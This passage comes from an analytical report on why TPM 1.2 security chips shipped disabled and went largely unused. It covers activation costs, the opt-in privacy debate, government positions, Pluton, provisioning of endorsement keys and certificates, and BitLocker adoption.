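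Version 1.2 of the interface, which is separate from TPM 1.2, came out in February 2011. It introduced settings that let the firmware carry out certain requests without asking anyone. Among them, NoPPIProvision covers requests that prepare the chip for use, including enabling and activating it, and NoPPIClear covers clearing it. A manufacturer could ship a PC with NoPPIProvision set, and the buyer's IT department could then turn on the TPM with a script and a restart. The manufacturer had in effect consented in advance on the user's behalf, so malware with administrator rights could make the same requests without the user's approval.

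This partly answered the complaint from PwC's Boudewijn Kiljan that the specification described only manual activation. But by then, hundreds of millions of PCs with TPMs had already shipped with older firmware. The interface outlasted TPM 1.2, and the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Specific Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) still refers to it for TPM 2.0, whose chips are on by default.

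### The labour for 30,000 machines

Suppose a company has 30,000 PCs with the chip turned off, about as many as PwC had migrated by 2010, and sends a technician to each one. There is no published figure for how long each visit took, so assume ten minutes to find the user, enter the menu, restart once or twice and check the result.

30,000 machines × 10 minutes = 300,000 minutes = 5,000 hours

At eight hours a day and 220 working days a year, 5,000 hours is nearly three years of work for one person. If a technician's time costs $50 an hour, the total is $250,000, or a little over $8 per machine. On these assumptions, switching on the chip cost at least eight times the $1 its designers had allowed for the chip itself.

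This estimate depends most on the assumed ten minutes per machine. Five minutes would halve the total to 2,500 hours, and twenty would double it to 10,000. A technician working through a room of identical desktops might need less than five. For a salesperson's laptop that is in the office once a month, travelling to it or arranging an appointment would take longer than the work.

With the Physical Presence Interface, the company can send a request to every PC and let the users answer the prompt. If this takes each user two minutes, and one in ten machines still needs a ten-minute visit because the user declined or the firmware was too old, the users spend 1,000 hours in total and the technicians 500. Even if half of the machines needed a visit, the total would be 3,500 hours, well below 5,000. The users may spend less extra time than this, since office PCs restart for updates anyway.

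The third option is to buy machines with the chip already on. The specification provided for this from the start. In one of its examples, a corporate customer receives its PCs in S5 so that the IT department can take ownership of each chip over the network when the machine first connects. Ke recommended the same to large companies that wanted to deploy BitLocker without touching each machine, and Microsoft's Windows 7 guide mentions such arrangements with manufacturers.

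Buying PCs with the chip already on is a security risk, because the first program that tries can take ownership of a chip in S5. The PC is exposed only briefly if it goes straight from the factory to the company's network, and if malware does take ownership first, a person at the machine can still clear the chip. For most companies, this was probably a reasonable risk to take to save thousands of hours of work.

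Ordering PCs with the chip turned on did not help with machines a company already had. A company with 30,000 PCs that replaced a quarter of them each year would get 7,500 with the chip on in the first year and would need four years to replace them all. Buyers also had to ask for the setting when ordering, and if Sprague was right about how few executives knew they had the chip, not many would have asked.

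## Why manufacturers shipped the chip turned off

Manufacturers were advised to ship the TPM 1.2 disabled, inactive and without an owner, for political as well as technical reasons. In the early 2000s, critics accused the industry of putting a tracking number in every PC and handing control of the machine to software companies. The Trusted Computing Group could answer that the chip did nothing until its owner chose to turn it on. The group called this policy opt-in and made it one of its published principles in 2005.

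### A unique key in every PC

Intel had already had trouble with a hardware identifier, a serial number that software could read in its Pentium III processor, launched in 1999. The Article 29 Working Party, the European Union's advisory body on data protection, recalled in its *Working Document on Trusted Computing Platforms* (2004) that attempts to use such identifiers "faced setbacks because of the risks to privacy". Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, connected the episode to the TPM in *‘Trusted Computing’ Frequently Asked Questions* (2003). He thought the public reaction had led Intel to pause, form a consortium with Microsoft and others, and "seek safety in numbers".

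The TPM's endorsement key revived the worry, because it is unique to each chip and the owner cannot replace it. A bank, a shop and a newspaper could compare records and recognise the same PC if it signed every attestation with this key. Signing with separate identity keys avoids this, but the bank still needs assurance that an identity key belongs to a real TPM.

The first solution was a trusted third party, the *privacy certification authority*. The PC sends the authority its endorsement key, and the authority issues a certificate for a new identity key. The bank sees only that certificate, and the PC can use a different identity key for every service. But the authority can link all the identities it has certified for one machine. Version 1.2 added *Direct Anonymous Attestation*, which lets a TPM prove that it is genuine without disclosing its endorsement key to anyone. It uses a zero-knowledge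 proof, a way of proving a statement without revealing anything else.

The Working Party welcomed the new method but pointed out that each application would choose between the two, so users had no guarantee of getting the more private one. It also objected to using the word "anonymity" where someone could still link the data to a person or build a profile.

David Safford of IBM Research replied to the critics in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (2002). TCPA was the consortium's earlier name. He acknowledged that the endorsement key "uniquely identifies the platform" and advised privacy-conscious users to turn it off. He added that the key could prove a chip genuine only if someone, such as the manufacturer, had recorded it, and that IBM had never recorded any keys because no customer had asked. IBM's early chips therefore could not obtain certified identities. However, any software that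 could read the key could still have used it as a crude serial number.

### Control and lock-in

Anderson objected mainly to who would control the new PCs. He argued that they would be more trustworthy for software vendors and the content industry but less trustworthy for their owners. Richard Stallman's 2002 essay *Can You Trust Your Computer?* called the technology "treacherous computing". Stallman, who founded the free software movement, expected programs to use secret keys in the hardware to decide which other programs could run and which documents people could open. Both men thought film and music companies would use the technology for digital rights management (DRM), which restricts what buyers can do with a copy.

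Anderson considered the effect on competition more important than that on music. In 2003, a law firm that wanted to move from Microsoft Office to the free OpenOffice had to install the software, train its staff and convert its files. Once it held protected documents from perhaps a thousand clients, it would also need a signed certificate from each client to move them. Anderson cited a finding from economics that a software company is worth about as much as it would cost all its customers to switch to a competitor. A feature that makes switching harder is therefore valuable to the company even if customers get nothing from it.

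In *Trusted Computing: Promise and Risk* (2003), Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, explained how attestation could cause this. Some online banks "required" Microsoft's browser, but customers with other browsers set them to impersonate it, and the bank could not tell. With attestation, the bank would know and could refuse to deal with anyone whose software it disliked. Schoen thought the bank's uncertainty benefited PC owners, because companies cannot force people to use particular software if they have no way to check.

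A year later, Schoen (2004), in *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles*, argued that attestation could reduce competition even if nobody intended it to. A service that checks attestations has to decide which systems to accept. Examining a new one might cost millions of dollars, so the service starts with the most common. Users of a rare system are turned away, which makes the system rarer still and gives the service even less reason to examine it. Developers of minority systems had been able to do the compatibility work themselves, as the Samba project did when it worked out Microsoft's file-sharing protocol without Microsoft's help. Under attestation, this work would achieve nothing unless the larger company also spent money on accepting the result.

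Safford answered some of the technical claims well. Contrary to what critics had earlier stated as fact, the chip could not control which programs ran, and the specification contained no list of approved hardware or revoked serial numbers. A serious DRM system would also need to resist physical attack by the computer's owner, and IBM's chip had little protection against that. But the lock-in Schoen described requires only sealing and attestation, and the specification included both. Safford's reply was strongest on what the chip did in 2002, but the critics worried mainly about what companies would do with it once most PCs had one.

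Stallman later revised his assessment twice. In 2015 he wrote that the TPM had been "a total failure" as a way of checking DRM software, and that the chips in PCs were not dangerous. In 2022 he wrote that TPM 2.0 did support attestation and could support DRM, so the threat had become real. His example of attestation in use came from phones. Google's SafetyNet service checks that a phone runs an official version of Android, so some banking apps do not work on GrapheneOS, a modified version. This closely resembles Schoen's bank example, except that the phones' owners had never had to turn anything on.

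### Was an off switch an answer?

The industry's standard reply was that nobody had to use the chip. Anderson agreed that owners could turn it off, but warned that they would then lose the keys to their files and bank accounts. He wrote that by 2008 the consequences of turning it off might be "simply intolerable". But most owners in 2008 had a chip that was off or idle, and they lost nothing by it because hardly any file or service required one.

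Schoen similarly objected that a right to refuse is worth little if refusing means losing access to a bank. He proposed a different safeguard, *Owner Override*, which would let an owner physically at the machine produce an attestation describing software of the owner's choice instead of the software actually running. A virus could not do this, so a company could still detect tampering that the owner did not know about. But attestation could no longer stop cheating in online games or protect data from a recipient the sender distrusted.

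The EFF's central complaint was that the chip gave outsiders a reliable way to check up on its owner. With Owner Override, the chip could have been on from the factory without giving them one, but the Trusted Computing Group did not adopt it. An off switch protects an individual owner less than Owner Override would have, because a powerful company can still insist that the chip be on. It protects owners collectively as long as most chips are off, since a bank that demanded attestations in 2008 would have turned away nearly all its customers.

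### What the 2005 principles asked for

The group's best practices committee published version 1.0 of its *Design, Implementation, and Usage Principles for TPM-Based Platforms* in May 2005, after consulting critics such as the EFF on a draft. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2005) quotes the document's central rule, "TPM is opt-in." Under the principles, an owner's decision to use the technology should be one of "positive assent". Applications should give notice before tying data to a machine, services should not require a TPM unless they need that level of security, and companies should not coerce people into using the chip.

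The principles were not binding. The group described them as guidance, and it owned no patents that it could have refused to license to an offender. It acknowledged that it could do little about a manufacturer determined to subvert them. Schoen had also found that the draft made a large exception, accepting coercion where it was "completely appropriate", for instance where an industry considered it necessary to stay in business.

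The passages in the Stanford commentary concern the decision to use the chip and do not specify whether it should ship on or off. A manufacturer could arguably have met the "positive assent" rule with a chip that was already on, if Windows asked the owner before using it. The principles also include a warning to designers against reducing the owner's control to "a single all-or-nothing participation", and a firmware setting that turns off the whole chip fits that description.

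Manufacturers nevertheless had good reason to interpret opt-in as shipping the chip turned off. The 2003 specification already recommended that state, and leaving the chip off was the simplest way to comply. Critics and authorities had asked for a wider range of things, as the table shows.

| Source | What it asked for | Chip off at delivery? |
|---|---|---|
| TPM 1.2 design document, 2003 | Delivery with the chip disabled, inactive and unowned | Yes, as a recommendation |
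| Schoen, 2003 | Owner control over what an attestation reports | No |
| Article 29 Working Party, 2004 | Clear information, and protection that does not depend on steps the user takes | Not specified |
| Trusted Computing Group principles, May 2005 | The owner's positive assent to use | Not in the passages on opt-in that the Stanford commentary quotes |
| German interior ministry, 2012 | Owner control, and delivery with the security functions deactivated | Yes |

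The Canadian consumer group PIAC asked only that remote attestation require opt-in consent. A chip that protected the disk key but reported nothing to anyone would have satisfied the group. Manufacturers instead turned off the whole chip, including functions that hardly anyone had objected to.

The Working Party also rejected the claim by some of the group's members that individuals had a free and full choice under opt-in. In the companies most likely to use the chip, the employer is the owner and decides whether the chip is on, while the employee is only a user.

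### What a manufacturer gained by leaving it off

Computer makers did not publish their reasons in any detail, but their incentives are fairly clear. A chip that is off cannot lock users out of their disks after a firmware update, and it causes no support calls about lost owner passwords. It also gives privacy campaigners less to criticize. Bad publicity was a real risk. In slides for a talk on trusted computing, Weis and Bogk (2004) recalled that the German magazine *CHIP* had named the industry alliance "brake of the year" in its highlights of the 2003 CeBIT trade fair.

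Manufacturers would have gained little by turning the chip on. The benefits went mainly to buyers and to the companies that sold software for managing TPMs. A PC could also meet a purchasing rule like the US Defense Department's with its chip turned off.

Even a small support cost would have mattered for a part that was supposed to add no more than a dollar to the price of a PC. To use invented numbers, if turning the chip on led to one extra support call for every 200 machines, and each call cost the manufacturer $20, the added cost would be 10 cents per machine.

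$20 ÷ 200 = $0.10 per machine

That is a tenth of the chip's whole budget. A chip that is on but unused would probably cause fewer calls than this, so support costs alone may not explain the default. But the manufacturer had no benefit to offset even a few cents of cost unless a customer asked for the chip to be on. Manufacturers were willing to arrange this for large customers who asked. IBM decided not to record endorsement keys for the same reason, as no customer had asked for them.

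### NSA's case against opt-in

The US National Security Agency blamed opt-in for much of the problem in *The Case for Turning on Trusted Platform Modules*. The paper is undated, but its contents date it to 2011. It describes version 1.20 of the Physical Presence Interface specification, dated 15 February 2011, as recently approved. It also says over 400 million TPMs had shipped in eight years, and the first widely deployed chips date from 2003. By September 2011 the industry was already using a figure of 500 million.

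NSA argued that manufacturers had implemented the 2005 guidance in different ways. Several major manufacturers shipped the chip turned off, and even one company's product lines could differ. Application developers therefore could not predict what state a customer's TPM would be in, which discouraged them from using it. According to NSA, opt-in had thus "inadvertently hindered" the integration of more than 400 million TPMs into companies' systems.

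NSA also thought that some manufacturers had understood "user" too narrowly. It read the guidance as including PC makers and service providers among the users of trusted computing, along with administrators and the people at the keyboard. Under that reading, a manufacturer could turn the chip on for its own purposes, such as protecting the firmware, and leave owners in control of their private information. This is hard to reconcile with the May 2005 version of the guidance, which gave the decision to the platform owner and defined the user as the individual currently using the system. However, NSA was citing version 2.0, from December 2005, which may have been broader.

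The claim that the off state got in the way is well supported. Osborn and Challener also considered it the biggest hindrance to TPM 1.2, and Microsoft's BitLocker team had to help design a new firmware interface because of it. It is much less certain that opt-in was the main reason the chips went unused.

The opt-in principles published in 2005 cannot have caused the chip's early lack of use. In January 2004, sixteen months before they came out, the Article 29 Working Party found that applications were still relatively undeveloped, that nobody had a viable economic model for the chip's privacy functions, and that the specifications had "hardly been used in practice". The recommendation to ship chips turned off predated the principles, so it may have contributed, but the technology was also new in 2004.

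The direct cost of turning the chips on, roughly $8 per machine, also looks too small to explain why companies left them off. Sprague put the cost of everything a PC needed for trusted computing at $300. If he was even roughly right, a company that balked at the total would still have balked without the $8. PwC paid for activation and still reached little more than half its users in two years.

NSA's stronger point is the indirect effect on developers. A program that can count on a working TPM is easier to write and support than one that has to handle a chip in any of eight states. But in early 2008, respondents to Aberdeen's survey estimated that only somewhat more than half of existing PCs supported trusted computing. Shipping all of those chips turned on would have made the TPM more attractive to developers, but they would still have needed a second method for the remaining machines.

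Microsoft released BitLocker even though manufacturers shipped the chip turned off, so BitLocker's use provides some evidence of demand. KuppingerCole described that use as low, which suggests weak demand, but the firmware prompt and BitLocker's restriction to certain Windows editions may also have limited its use.

Opt-in probably contributed to the low use, but it was a secondary cause until there was more software that people wanted to run. NSA's figure of 400 million is best read as the number of chips shipped. It includes home PCs that no company would have managed and chips that customers had ordered switched on, so it greatly overstates how many more would have been in use if the chips had shipped turned on by default. Stronger evidence than any of these arguments would come from shipping the same model of business PC with the chip on to some customers and off to others, then counting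 how many in each group used it, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

### Different governments, different defaults

Manufacturers shipped the same designs with different default settings, partly because governments wanted different things. In its paper, NSA presented its position as that of the United States. It advocated letting manufacturers deliver TPMs that did not require someone at the machine to opt in. It therefore endorsed the new version of the Physical Presence Interface, whose settings let manufacturers meet different privacy requirements. NSA acknowledged that the US, the UK and the EU shared the same privacy goals but sometimes implemented them differently.

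Germany took nearly the opposite position on the default. Its interior ministry published a white paper on trusted computing on 19 November 2012. According to the Free Software Foundation Europe, which had campaigned on the issue and welcomed both demands, the ministry wanted device owners to have complete control over all trusted computing functions in their devices and to give "conscious and informed consent" before anyone else took over that control (FSFE, 2012). FSFE quoted the paper as saying that the functions had to be deactivated on delivery. Owners also had to be able to turn them off again later without harming hardware or software that did not use them.

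This last condition goes further than a simple off switch, but it does not solve Anderson's problem, because a bank's program that *does* use the chip could still stop working when the owner turns the chip off. The white paper came too late to explain why chips were off in 2008 or 2011. It mattered more for later chips, because manufacturers and Microsoft were by then moving towards having them on from the start, and the ministry was asking them not to.

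International manufacturers commonly sold PCs in China with the TPM disabled or left out because of the country's restrictions on foreign cryptography. Regulations from 1999 prohibited the sale of foreign encryption products and required government approval for imports, and a TPM generates keys and encrypts data. The China chapter of WIK (2008), a German study of trusted computing, covers the debate over the TPM as an encryption tool. China also developed its own chip, the Trusted Cryptography Module, which used Chinese algorithms.

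A PC maker that used one circuit board worldwide could satisfy all three governments most easily by providing a setting to turn the TPM on or off, or by making the chip an optional part. This made sense for the manufacturer, but it added to the inconsistency that NSA complained about. It also means that nobody can tell from a disabled chip in a Chinese office whether its owner wanted it. An American company could turn on its TPMs with some effort, but its Chinese branch might have had no TPM that it was allowed to use.

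### Pluton, ten years later

Microsoft announced another security processor, Pluton, in 2020. It sits inside the main processor, so a thief cannot tap the connection between the two, and it can act as the PC's TPM. Microsoft supplies its firmware and can update it through Windows Update. The first laptops with Pluton came out in 2022 and used AMD's Ryzen 6000 processors.

Microsoft let PC makers choose among three configurations: Pluton as the TPM, Pluton as a security processor for other purposes, or Pluton turned off. Lenovo told The Register in 2022 that Pluton would be off by default on that year's ThinkPads, although customers could turn it on. Dell told The Register that Pluton did not fit its approach to hardware security for business PCs. A decade after NSA's paper, manufacturers again controlled whether a new security processor was on, and it was again reaching customers turned off.

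Shipping ThinkPads with Pluton off had milder consequences than shipping laptops with the TPM off in 2008, because the earlier laptops had no other TPM to use. Windows 11 requires TPM 2.0, so a ThinkPad with Pluton off shipped with another TPM turned on. BitLocker and other programs could use that TPM, and their developers did not have to care whether Pluton was available.

In May 2024, Microsoft announced that Pluton would be enabled by default on all Copilot+ PCs, its label for Windows computers with hardware for running AI models. On other PCs, manufacturers still chose the default.

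## Setting up ownership, keys and certificates across a fleet

A new TPM 1.2 chip had no owner or storage root key, even after it was switched on. Many chips also came without an endorsement certificate, and some without an endorsement key, so other machines had no good basis for trusting their reports. IT departments had to supply whatever was missing on each PC.

Segall's 2012 training course slides, *TPM Provisioning*, treat these later steps as more sensitive than switching the chip on. If a company wrongly thinks a chip is on, the chip doesn't work, but no security is lost. But an attacker whose key the company records as the chip's key can impersonate that chip from then on, undetected.

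### The provisioning sequence

The order below is Segall's, except for the backup at the end, which comes from Microsoft's advice to administrators.

1. A technician starts the PC from a CD holding a minimal Linux system with no network drivers. Malware on the PC's own disk then doesn't run and cannot pose as the TPM.
2. The technician creates an endorsement key if the chip has none. The key normally lasts for the life of the chip.
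3. The technician reads the public half of the key and saves it to a writable CD. This has to happen before anyone takes ownership, because reading the key afterwards is much more complicated. Segall also recommends writing down the key's fingerprint, a short hash, by hand.
4. The technician takes ownership, which sets two passwords and creates the storage root key.
5. The technician creates any other keys the company needs. Identity keys for signing quotes require the owner's approval, so it is easiest to create them while IT has the owner password to hand.
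6. The company's certification authority checks the saved endorsement key against the fingerprint. It then signs a certificate that gives details such as the machine's identifier and the chip's maker and version.
7. An administrator backs up whatever has to survive a repair, such as the owner password and the recovery keys for encrypted data.

A company that only wants disk encryption can skip much of this. Sealing requires an endorsement key, an owner and a storage root key, but the trusted CD, the recorded key and the certificate are needed only if a server will check the machine.

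Most commercial certification authorities expect a certificate request to be signed with the key being certified, but an endorsement key cannot sign such a request. The company therefore had to change its authority's software to accept requests without that signature. Segall thought this did not weaken security, because a key's signature on its own request does not make the key more trustworthy.

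With a certified endorsement key, the company can certify identity keys later without another visit. *Peacock* (2026), a paper on monitoring PC firmware, describes the basic exchange. A server checks the endorsement certificate and encrypts a secret with the public endorsement key. Only the TPM with the private key can decrypt it. The server then has to verify that the identity key belongs to the same TPM.

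The trusted CD is the expensive part, because a technician has to run it on every machine. Administrators can instead run a script remotely in Windows, an approach Segall calls "extremely low trust, but fast and scalable". Malware already on the PC could give the script a key chosen by the attacker. Segall recommends using the CD on new machines, which IT has to set up anyway, and on a small number of critical ones. The script is good enough for most PCs already in use, since they last only a few years. If the company signs the two groups' certificates with different keys, it can phase out the less trusted group later.

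If the CD takes 15 minutes per machine, the company with 30,000 PCs would need 7,500 hours to cover them all, on top of the 5,000 for switching the chips on. Covering only the quarter of the fleet it replaces each year would take 1,875 hours a year.

### The owner and the password

To take ownership, software chooses an owner password and a password for the storage root key, encrypts both with the public endorsement key and sends them to the chip. OmniOS's *Tspi_TPM_TakeOwnership* (2004), a programmer's reference page, states that this encryption requires the endorsement key, so a chip without one cannot have an owner. Microsoft's *Best practices for Trusted Platform Module Management* advised buyers to look for TPMs that came with the key. The chip generates a new storage root key each time somebody takes ownership.

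Programs need the storage root key's password nearly every time they load another TPM key. Segall strongly recommends setting this password to a publicly known value, which amounts to having no password. Anyone who wants to protect particular data with a password can create a separate key for that data.

The chip has no user accounts, so its owner is anyone who knows the owner password. Microsoft recommended that only an administrator or a separate privileged account hold the password, on behalf of the PC's owner. The holder can create identity keys, change the chip's settings, clear the chip, and reset the lockout that slows password guessing, but the password alone does not decrypt anything.

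Segall and Microsoft disagree about whether every PC should have a different owner password. Segall considers the owner password less critical than an administrator's password for the whole system and says that companies may want standard values to simplify management. Microsoft wanted a unique value on each machine, preferably a random one. If PCs share a password, an attacker who gets it from one of them could reset the lockout on any laptop stolen from the company, making the PIN easier to guess. Microsoft's advice is better for a company that already has a directory to store the passwords in, because unique passwords then add little work. A company without a directory could easily lose track of 30,000 different passwords.

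The directory was usually Active Directory, Microsoft's central database of a company's users and computers. An administrator could require every PC to store its TPM recovery information there, which is called escrow. According to Microsoft's *Initialize and Configure Ownership of the TPM*, set-up then failed with an error if the PC could not reach the directory, for example because of a firewall or an unplugged cable. This requirement ensured that every chip's password was recorded, but a travelling salesperson's laptop had to be on the company network during set-up. On a single PC, the wizard offered to save the password to a file and print it.

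If a company loses the owner password, existing keys keep working, so users may not notice. But when an administrator needs to create an identity key or change a setting, the company has to clear the chip and provision it again. Clearing the chip makes everything that depends on the storage root key unreadable.

Segall also mentions reports that taking ownership with the Windows 7 tool left a TPM usable only by BitLocker. If these reports were right, a company that began with disk encryption and later wanted attestation would have had to clear its chips and start over.

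### Chips without certificates

The standard was supposed to spare buyers most of the certification work. The chip maker would create the endorsement key during manufacture and store a signed certificate in the chip, so that anyone who trusted the maker could trust the chip. Segall paraphrases the certificate as "I created this TPM, and this is its root key".

According to Segall, many makers in 2012 included no endorsement key. Most of those that did include one left out the certificate, and where there was a certificate, it was unclear how to verify it. Balfe, Gallery and colleagues had found much the same in a 2008 paper for the *Research Workshop on Challenges for Trusted Computing* at ETISS, a European summer school. Only Infineon's TPMs came with endorsement certificates, and the researchers knew of no PC with a platform certificate, the PC maker's statement that it had built the TPM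 in correctly. Neither source counted chips. The Trusted Computing Group wrote in its *Infrastructure CMC Profile for EK/Platform Certificate Enrollment for TPMv1.2 Specification* that people often assume manufacturers issue these certificates, but "in practice, this is often not the case".

When a server receives a quote from a laptop whose chip has no certificate, the exchange proves that the other side holds a private key, but not that the key is inside a chip. A program without a TPM could generate its own key pair, present the public half as an endorsement key, and sign a quote containing any PCR values. It could also decrypt any secret the server encrypted with that public key.

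Microsoft's *Key Attestation* lists three ways for Windows Server to decide whether to trust a TPM. It can look up a hash of the endorsement key in a list an administrator maintains, check a certificate against authorities the administrator has chosen, or accept the client's claim that the key comes from a TPM without verifying it. If the TPM has no certificate from its maker, the company has to compile the list or issue certificates itself, so it needs the trusted CD or something like it. The third method requires neither a list nor certificates, but it accepts imitation TPMs as well as real ones.

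A certificate from the company's own authority works well inside the company, but Balfe and colleagues pointed out that other authorities may not recognise it, and that a bank has little reason to rely on a key that a customer's employer certified. They considered a company-specific system relatively straightforward. A general one would require several kinds of certification authority that depended on each other's diligence, with no agreement on who was liable for mistakes.

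They also warned that old chips might never reach the same level of assurance, because a PC without the original certificates could probably obtain only lower-assurance ones later. A maker knows that a chip is genuine because it has just built the chip, but an authority that first sees the key over a network three years later has to rely on whatever the PC sends.

The factory is therefore the cheapest place to issue a certificate. The maker already has the chip in a controlled environment, can automate the signature, and produces a certificate that every verifier can use. If a buyer does the work instead, 15 minutes with the trusted CD at $50 an hour costs $12.50 per machine. That is more than twelve times what the TPM's designers had budgeted for the chip, and verifiers outside the company may not accept the resulting certificate. The same reasoning would apply to identity keys in AI chips.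 A chip shipped without a certificate can still encrypt disks, but it is unsuitable for remote attestation to anyone who hasn't examined the machine.

Makers may have left out the endorsement key partly to save production time. Svenda, Dufka and colleagues (2024) explain in *TPMScan* that a separate TPM chip takes seconds on average to generate an RSA key pair, but occasionally minutes. Makers process chips in batches, and the whole batch has to wait for the slowest chip. Early versions of the specification required the chip to generate its own endorsement key, while later ones let makers inject a key generated elsewhere. Svenda and colleagues give the delay only as the reason for this change, but leaving the key to the buyer would also have avoided the wait.

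Disk encryption with a TPM doesn't need certificates, so missing certificates cannot explain why so few people used the TPM for it. They did hinder attestation, but IBM, at least, had seen no customer demand for attestation.

### How far TPM 2.0 fixed the problem

In January 2015, the Trusted Computing Group (2015) conceded that provisioning had "historically posed some challenges" and announced a specification for issuing certificates after manufacture to chips that lacked them. Existing certification authorities could add support for it. By then, several hundred million TPM 1.2 chips had shipped. The makers of newer chips improved provisioning more than the specification did.

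*Trusted Platform Module 2.0*, the manual for the networking program strongSwan, explains that a TPM 2.0 derives its endorsement key from a secret seed unique to the chip. Software can therefore have the chip recreate the same key whenever needed. *Peacock* treats a certificate from the chip's maker as standard, either stored on the TPM or available from the maker's service.

Svenda and colleagues examined 78 firmware versions from six makers, nearly all TPM 2.0, and tested where the endorsement keys came from. They compared the first byte of each endorsement key with the first bytes of keys that the same kind of chip had generated itself. If the chip's own keys never began with that byte, the endorsement key must have come from outside. For one Infineon version, the distribution of 225 endorsement keys matched that of keys from a particular commercial key-generating device.

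Injection makes certification convenient because the maker has the public key on its own equipment before the chip leaves the factory. It also means a copy of the private key once existed outside the chip, where somebody could have stolen it.

The study did not count certificates. Evidence on them comes from makers' documents and a small survey, 3mdeb's *Research of EK certificate chain sizes*. STMicroelectronics' *ST Trusted Platform Module (TPM) endorsement key (EK) certificates* (2025) covers 20 products, and *Nuvoton Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Endorsement Key (EK) Certificate Chain* (Cohen, 2020) lists Nuvoton's certificates.

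| Maker | Origin of the endorsement key | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Infineon | Injected in two of three groups of versions, probably in the third | Chains of three on the chips 3mdeb tested |
| STMicroelectronics | Generated outside the chip, according to its security certification documents | Yes, with most root certificates signed by the outside authority GlobalSign |
| Nuvoton | Injected in at least one version | Yes, with a published list since June 2020 |
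| Intel, firmware TPM | No sign of injection | Available from a web address |
| AMD, firmware TPM | No sign of injection | None, according to 3mdeb |

3mdeb's result for AMD may not rule out a certificate that AMD supplies only online, as Intel does. The makers of separate chips seem to have largely fixed the problem Segall described, but firmware TPMs are less consistent. Nobody appears to have measured what share of TPMs in service have a certificate that a server can verify.

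A certificate is useful only if the verifier can trace it to an authority it trusts. A customer on Intel's support forum had a certificate, but the software reported that it could not find the issuer. Nuvoton revised its list of certificates eight times between June 2020 and May 2023 to add certificates and correct errors. A company with several brands of PC has to follow such changes for each maker.

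Even a valid certificate doesn't show which machine the TPM is in. Parno pointed out in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* that malware on one PC could pass off a genuine TPM in another as the local one. The server would receive a valid certificate and a good report, both from the wrong machine. As one remedy, Parno discusses having the manufacturer print a hash of the TPM's identity on the PC's case. Otherwise, the company has to record which key belongs to which PC, as in the third step of Segall's sequence.

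### Repairs, resale and firmware updates

Microsoft recommended TPMs physically secured to the system board, so a new motherboard normally brings a new TPM. The repaired laptop has the same user, disk and asset number, but an attestation server treats it as an unknown device. The table compares replacing the motherboard with clearing a TPM 1.2 chip.

| Item | After clearing | After a new motherboard | What to do beforehand |
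|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement key | Normally unchanged | Different | Plan to record and certify the new one |
| Owner password | Gone | None set for the new chip | Plan to update the directory |
| Storage root key | Destroyed | Left behind in the old chip | Nothing, since no backup is possible |
| Identity keys | Unusable | Unusable | Plan to create and certify new ones |
| Migratable keys | Unusable in the old chip | Unusable until moved | Move them to safe storage |
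| Sealed disk key | Impossible to unseal | Impossible to unseal | Keep a separate recovery key |

The restrictions that make TPM keys trustworthy also limit how they can be backed up. FIDIS, a European research network on digital identity, distinguishes migratable keys, which can leave the TPM, from non-migratable ones, which cannot. A company can back up a migratable key, but an outsider has no guarantee that a TPM generated it. A non-migratable key comes with that guarantee but is lost with the board. Version 1.2 added a type of migratable key that a TPM can certify, but using it meant setting up another authority to control the migration.

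Microsoft advises companies to recover encrypted data before clearing a PC's chip for resale. Clearing removes the company's secrets but normally leaves the endorsement key, so the company also has to delete that key from its list and revoke any certificate it issued for the PC. Otherwise, its server will still recognise the PC after it has been sold.

Firmware updates can affect the TPM's identity as well as sealed data. After Intel fixed a serious flaw (advisory SA-00086), the usual Linux tool could no longer fetch the endorsement certificate on repaired machines. In the mailing-list thread *some questions about Identity*, a developer explains the error by quoting a 2019 change by Imran Desai of Intel. The tool detects the repaired firmware and refers the administrator to a separate recovery program. An IT department that installed the fix on thousands of PCs would have had to run that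 program on each one before its server could check certificates again.

A firmware update may also fail to protect existing keys. In some older Intel firmware TPMs, Svenda and colleagues found a flaw that let them calculate a private key from nine of its signatures. The flaw affected elliptic-curve keys, a common alternative to RSA. Attackers can still exploit signatures made before the update, so a company has to replace the affected keys as well as the firmware. A server also has to check which firmware a TPM is running now, because a certificate from the factory cannot show this. In October 2025, the Trusted Computing Group published *EK Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version*, which gives guidance on obtaining the firmware version before trusting a key.

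## Why software left the chip idle

A company that had switched on its TPMs, taken ownership of them and recorded their keys still got no benefit without programs that used the chips. Few such programs existed before 2012. Most customers had the chip turned off, so developers had little reason to write for it, and the shortage of programs gave customers little reason to turn it on.

As a hypothetical example, suppose half of a program's customers have a TPM, and one in ten of those chips is turned on and has an owner. A feature that relies on the chip then works for 5 percent of customers. The developer has to give the other 95 percent another way to protect their keys, such as a password or a USB stick. That method also works for the 5 percent, so the TPM version becomes an optional extra that costs money to write, test and support.

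IT Business, a Canadian trade publication, recommended the TPM as the best protection for laptops shortly before Windows 7 came out in 2009. But it added that virtually all the disk encryption products that supported the chip could also run without it, using a USB stick or a smart card. Vendors could therefore sell to companies whose chips were off, and those companies could encrypt their laptops without turning the chips on.

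Operating system makers were best placed to end this deadlock because they could put a program that used the chip on every machine running their system.

### Windows and BitLocker

In 2005, PC makers were counting on Microsoft to make TPM software easier to use. William Deihl, a vice president at the PC maker Gateway, called the software "cryptic at best" in an interview for *Chip-Based Security Finds New IT Niches* (Spooner, 2005). He expected Windows Vista to help, and thought the market would grow rapidly "over the next couple of years".

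Vista came out in early 2007 with BitLocker, which became the chip's main use. But only the Ultimate and Enterprise editions included it, according to Microsoft's *BitLocker Drive Encryption in Windows Vista*, and the company's *BitLocker Drive Encryption in Windows 7* lists the same two for desktops and laptops. Even in those editions, BitLocker stayed off until somebody turned it on.

BitLocker didn't work with every TPM either. It required version 1.2, so it could not use the older version 1.1b chips. It also required Microsoft's own TPM driver, firmware that met the Trusted Computing Group's standard, and a second, unencrypted disk partition, which took up 1.5 gigabytes in Vista. Windows 7 needed only 100 megabytes and created the partition during installation. On some PCs, the firmware hid the TPM from Windows until somebody enabled it. Until then, BitLocker reported that "a TPM was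 not found", which users could take to mean that the PC had no chip.

CIO's *Survey finds low use of Microsoft encryption technology* describes how Opswat, a security software company, measured BitLocker use from 35,000 reports from computers running its software. A little over 8 percent of the computers had BitLocker, and it was encrypting on 1.47 percent of those. The article is undated, but it mentions Symantec's 2010 purchase of the encryption company PGP and no version of Windows after 7.

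35,000 × 8% ≈ 2,800 computers with BitLocker

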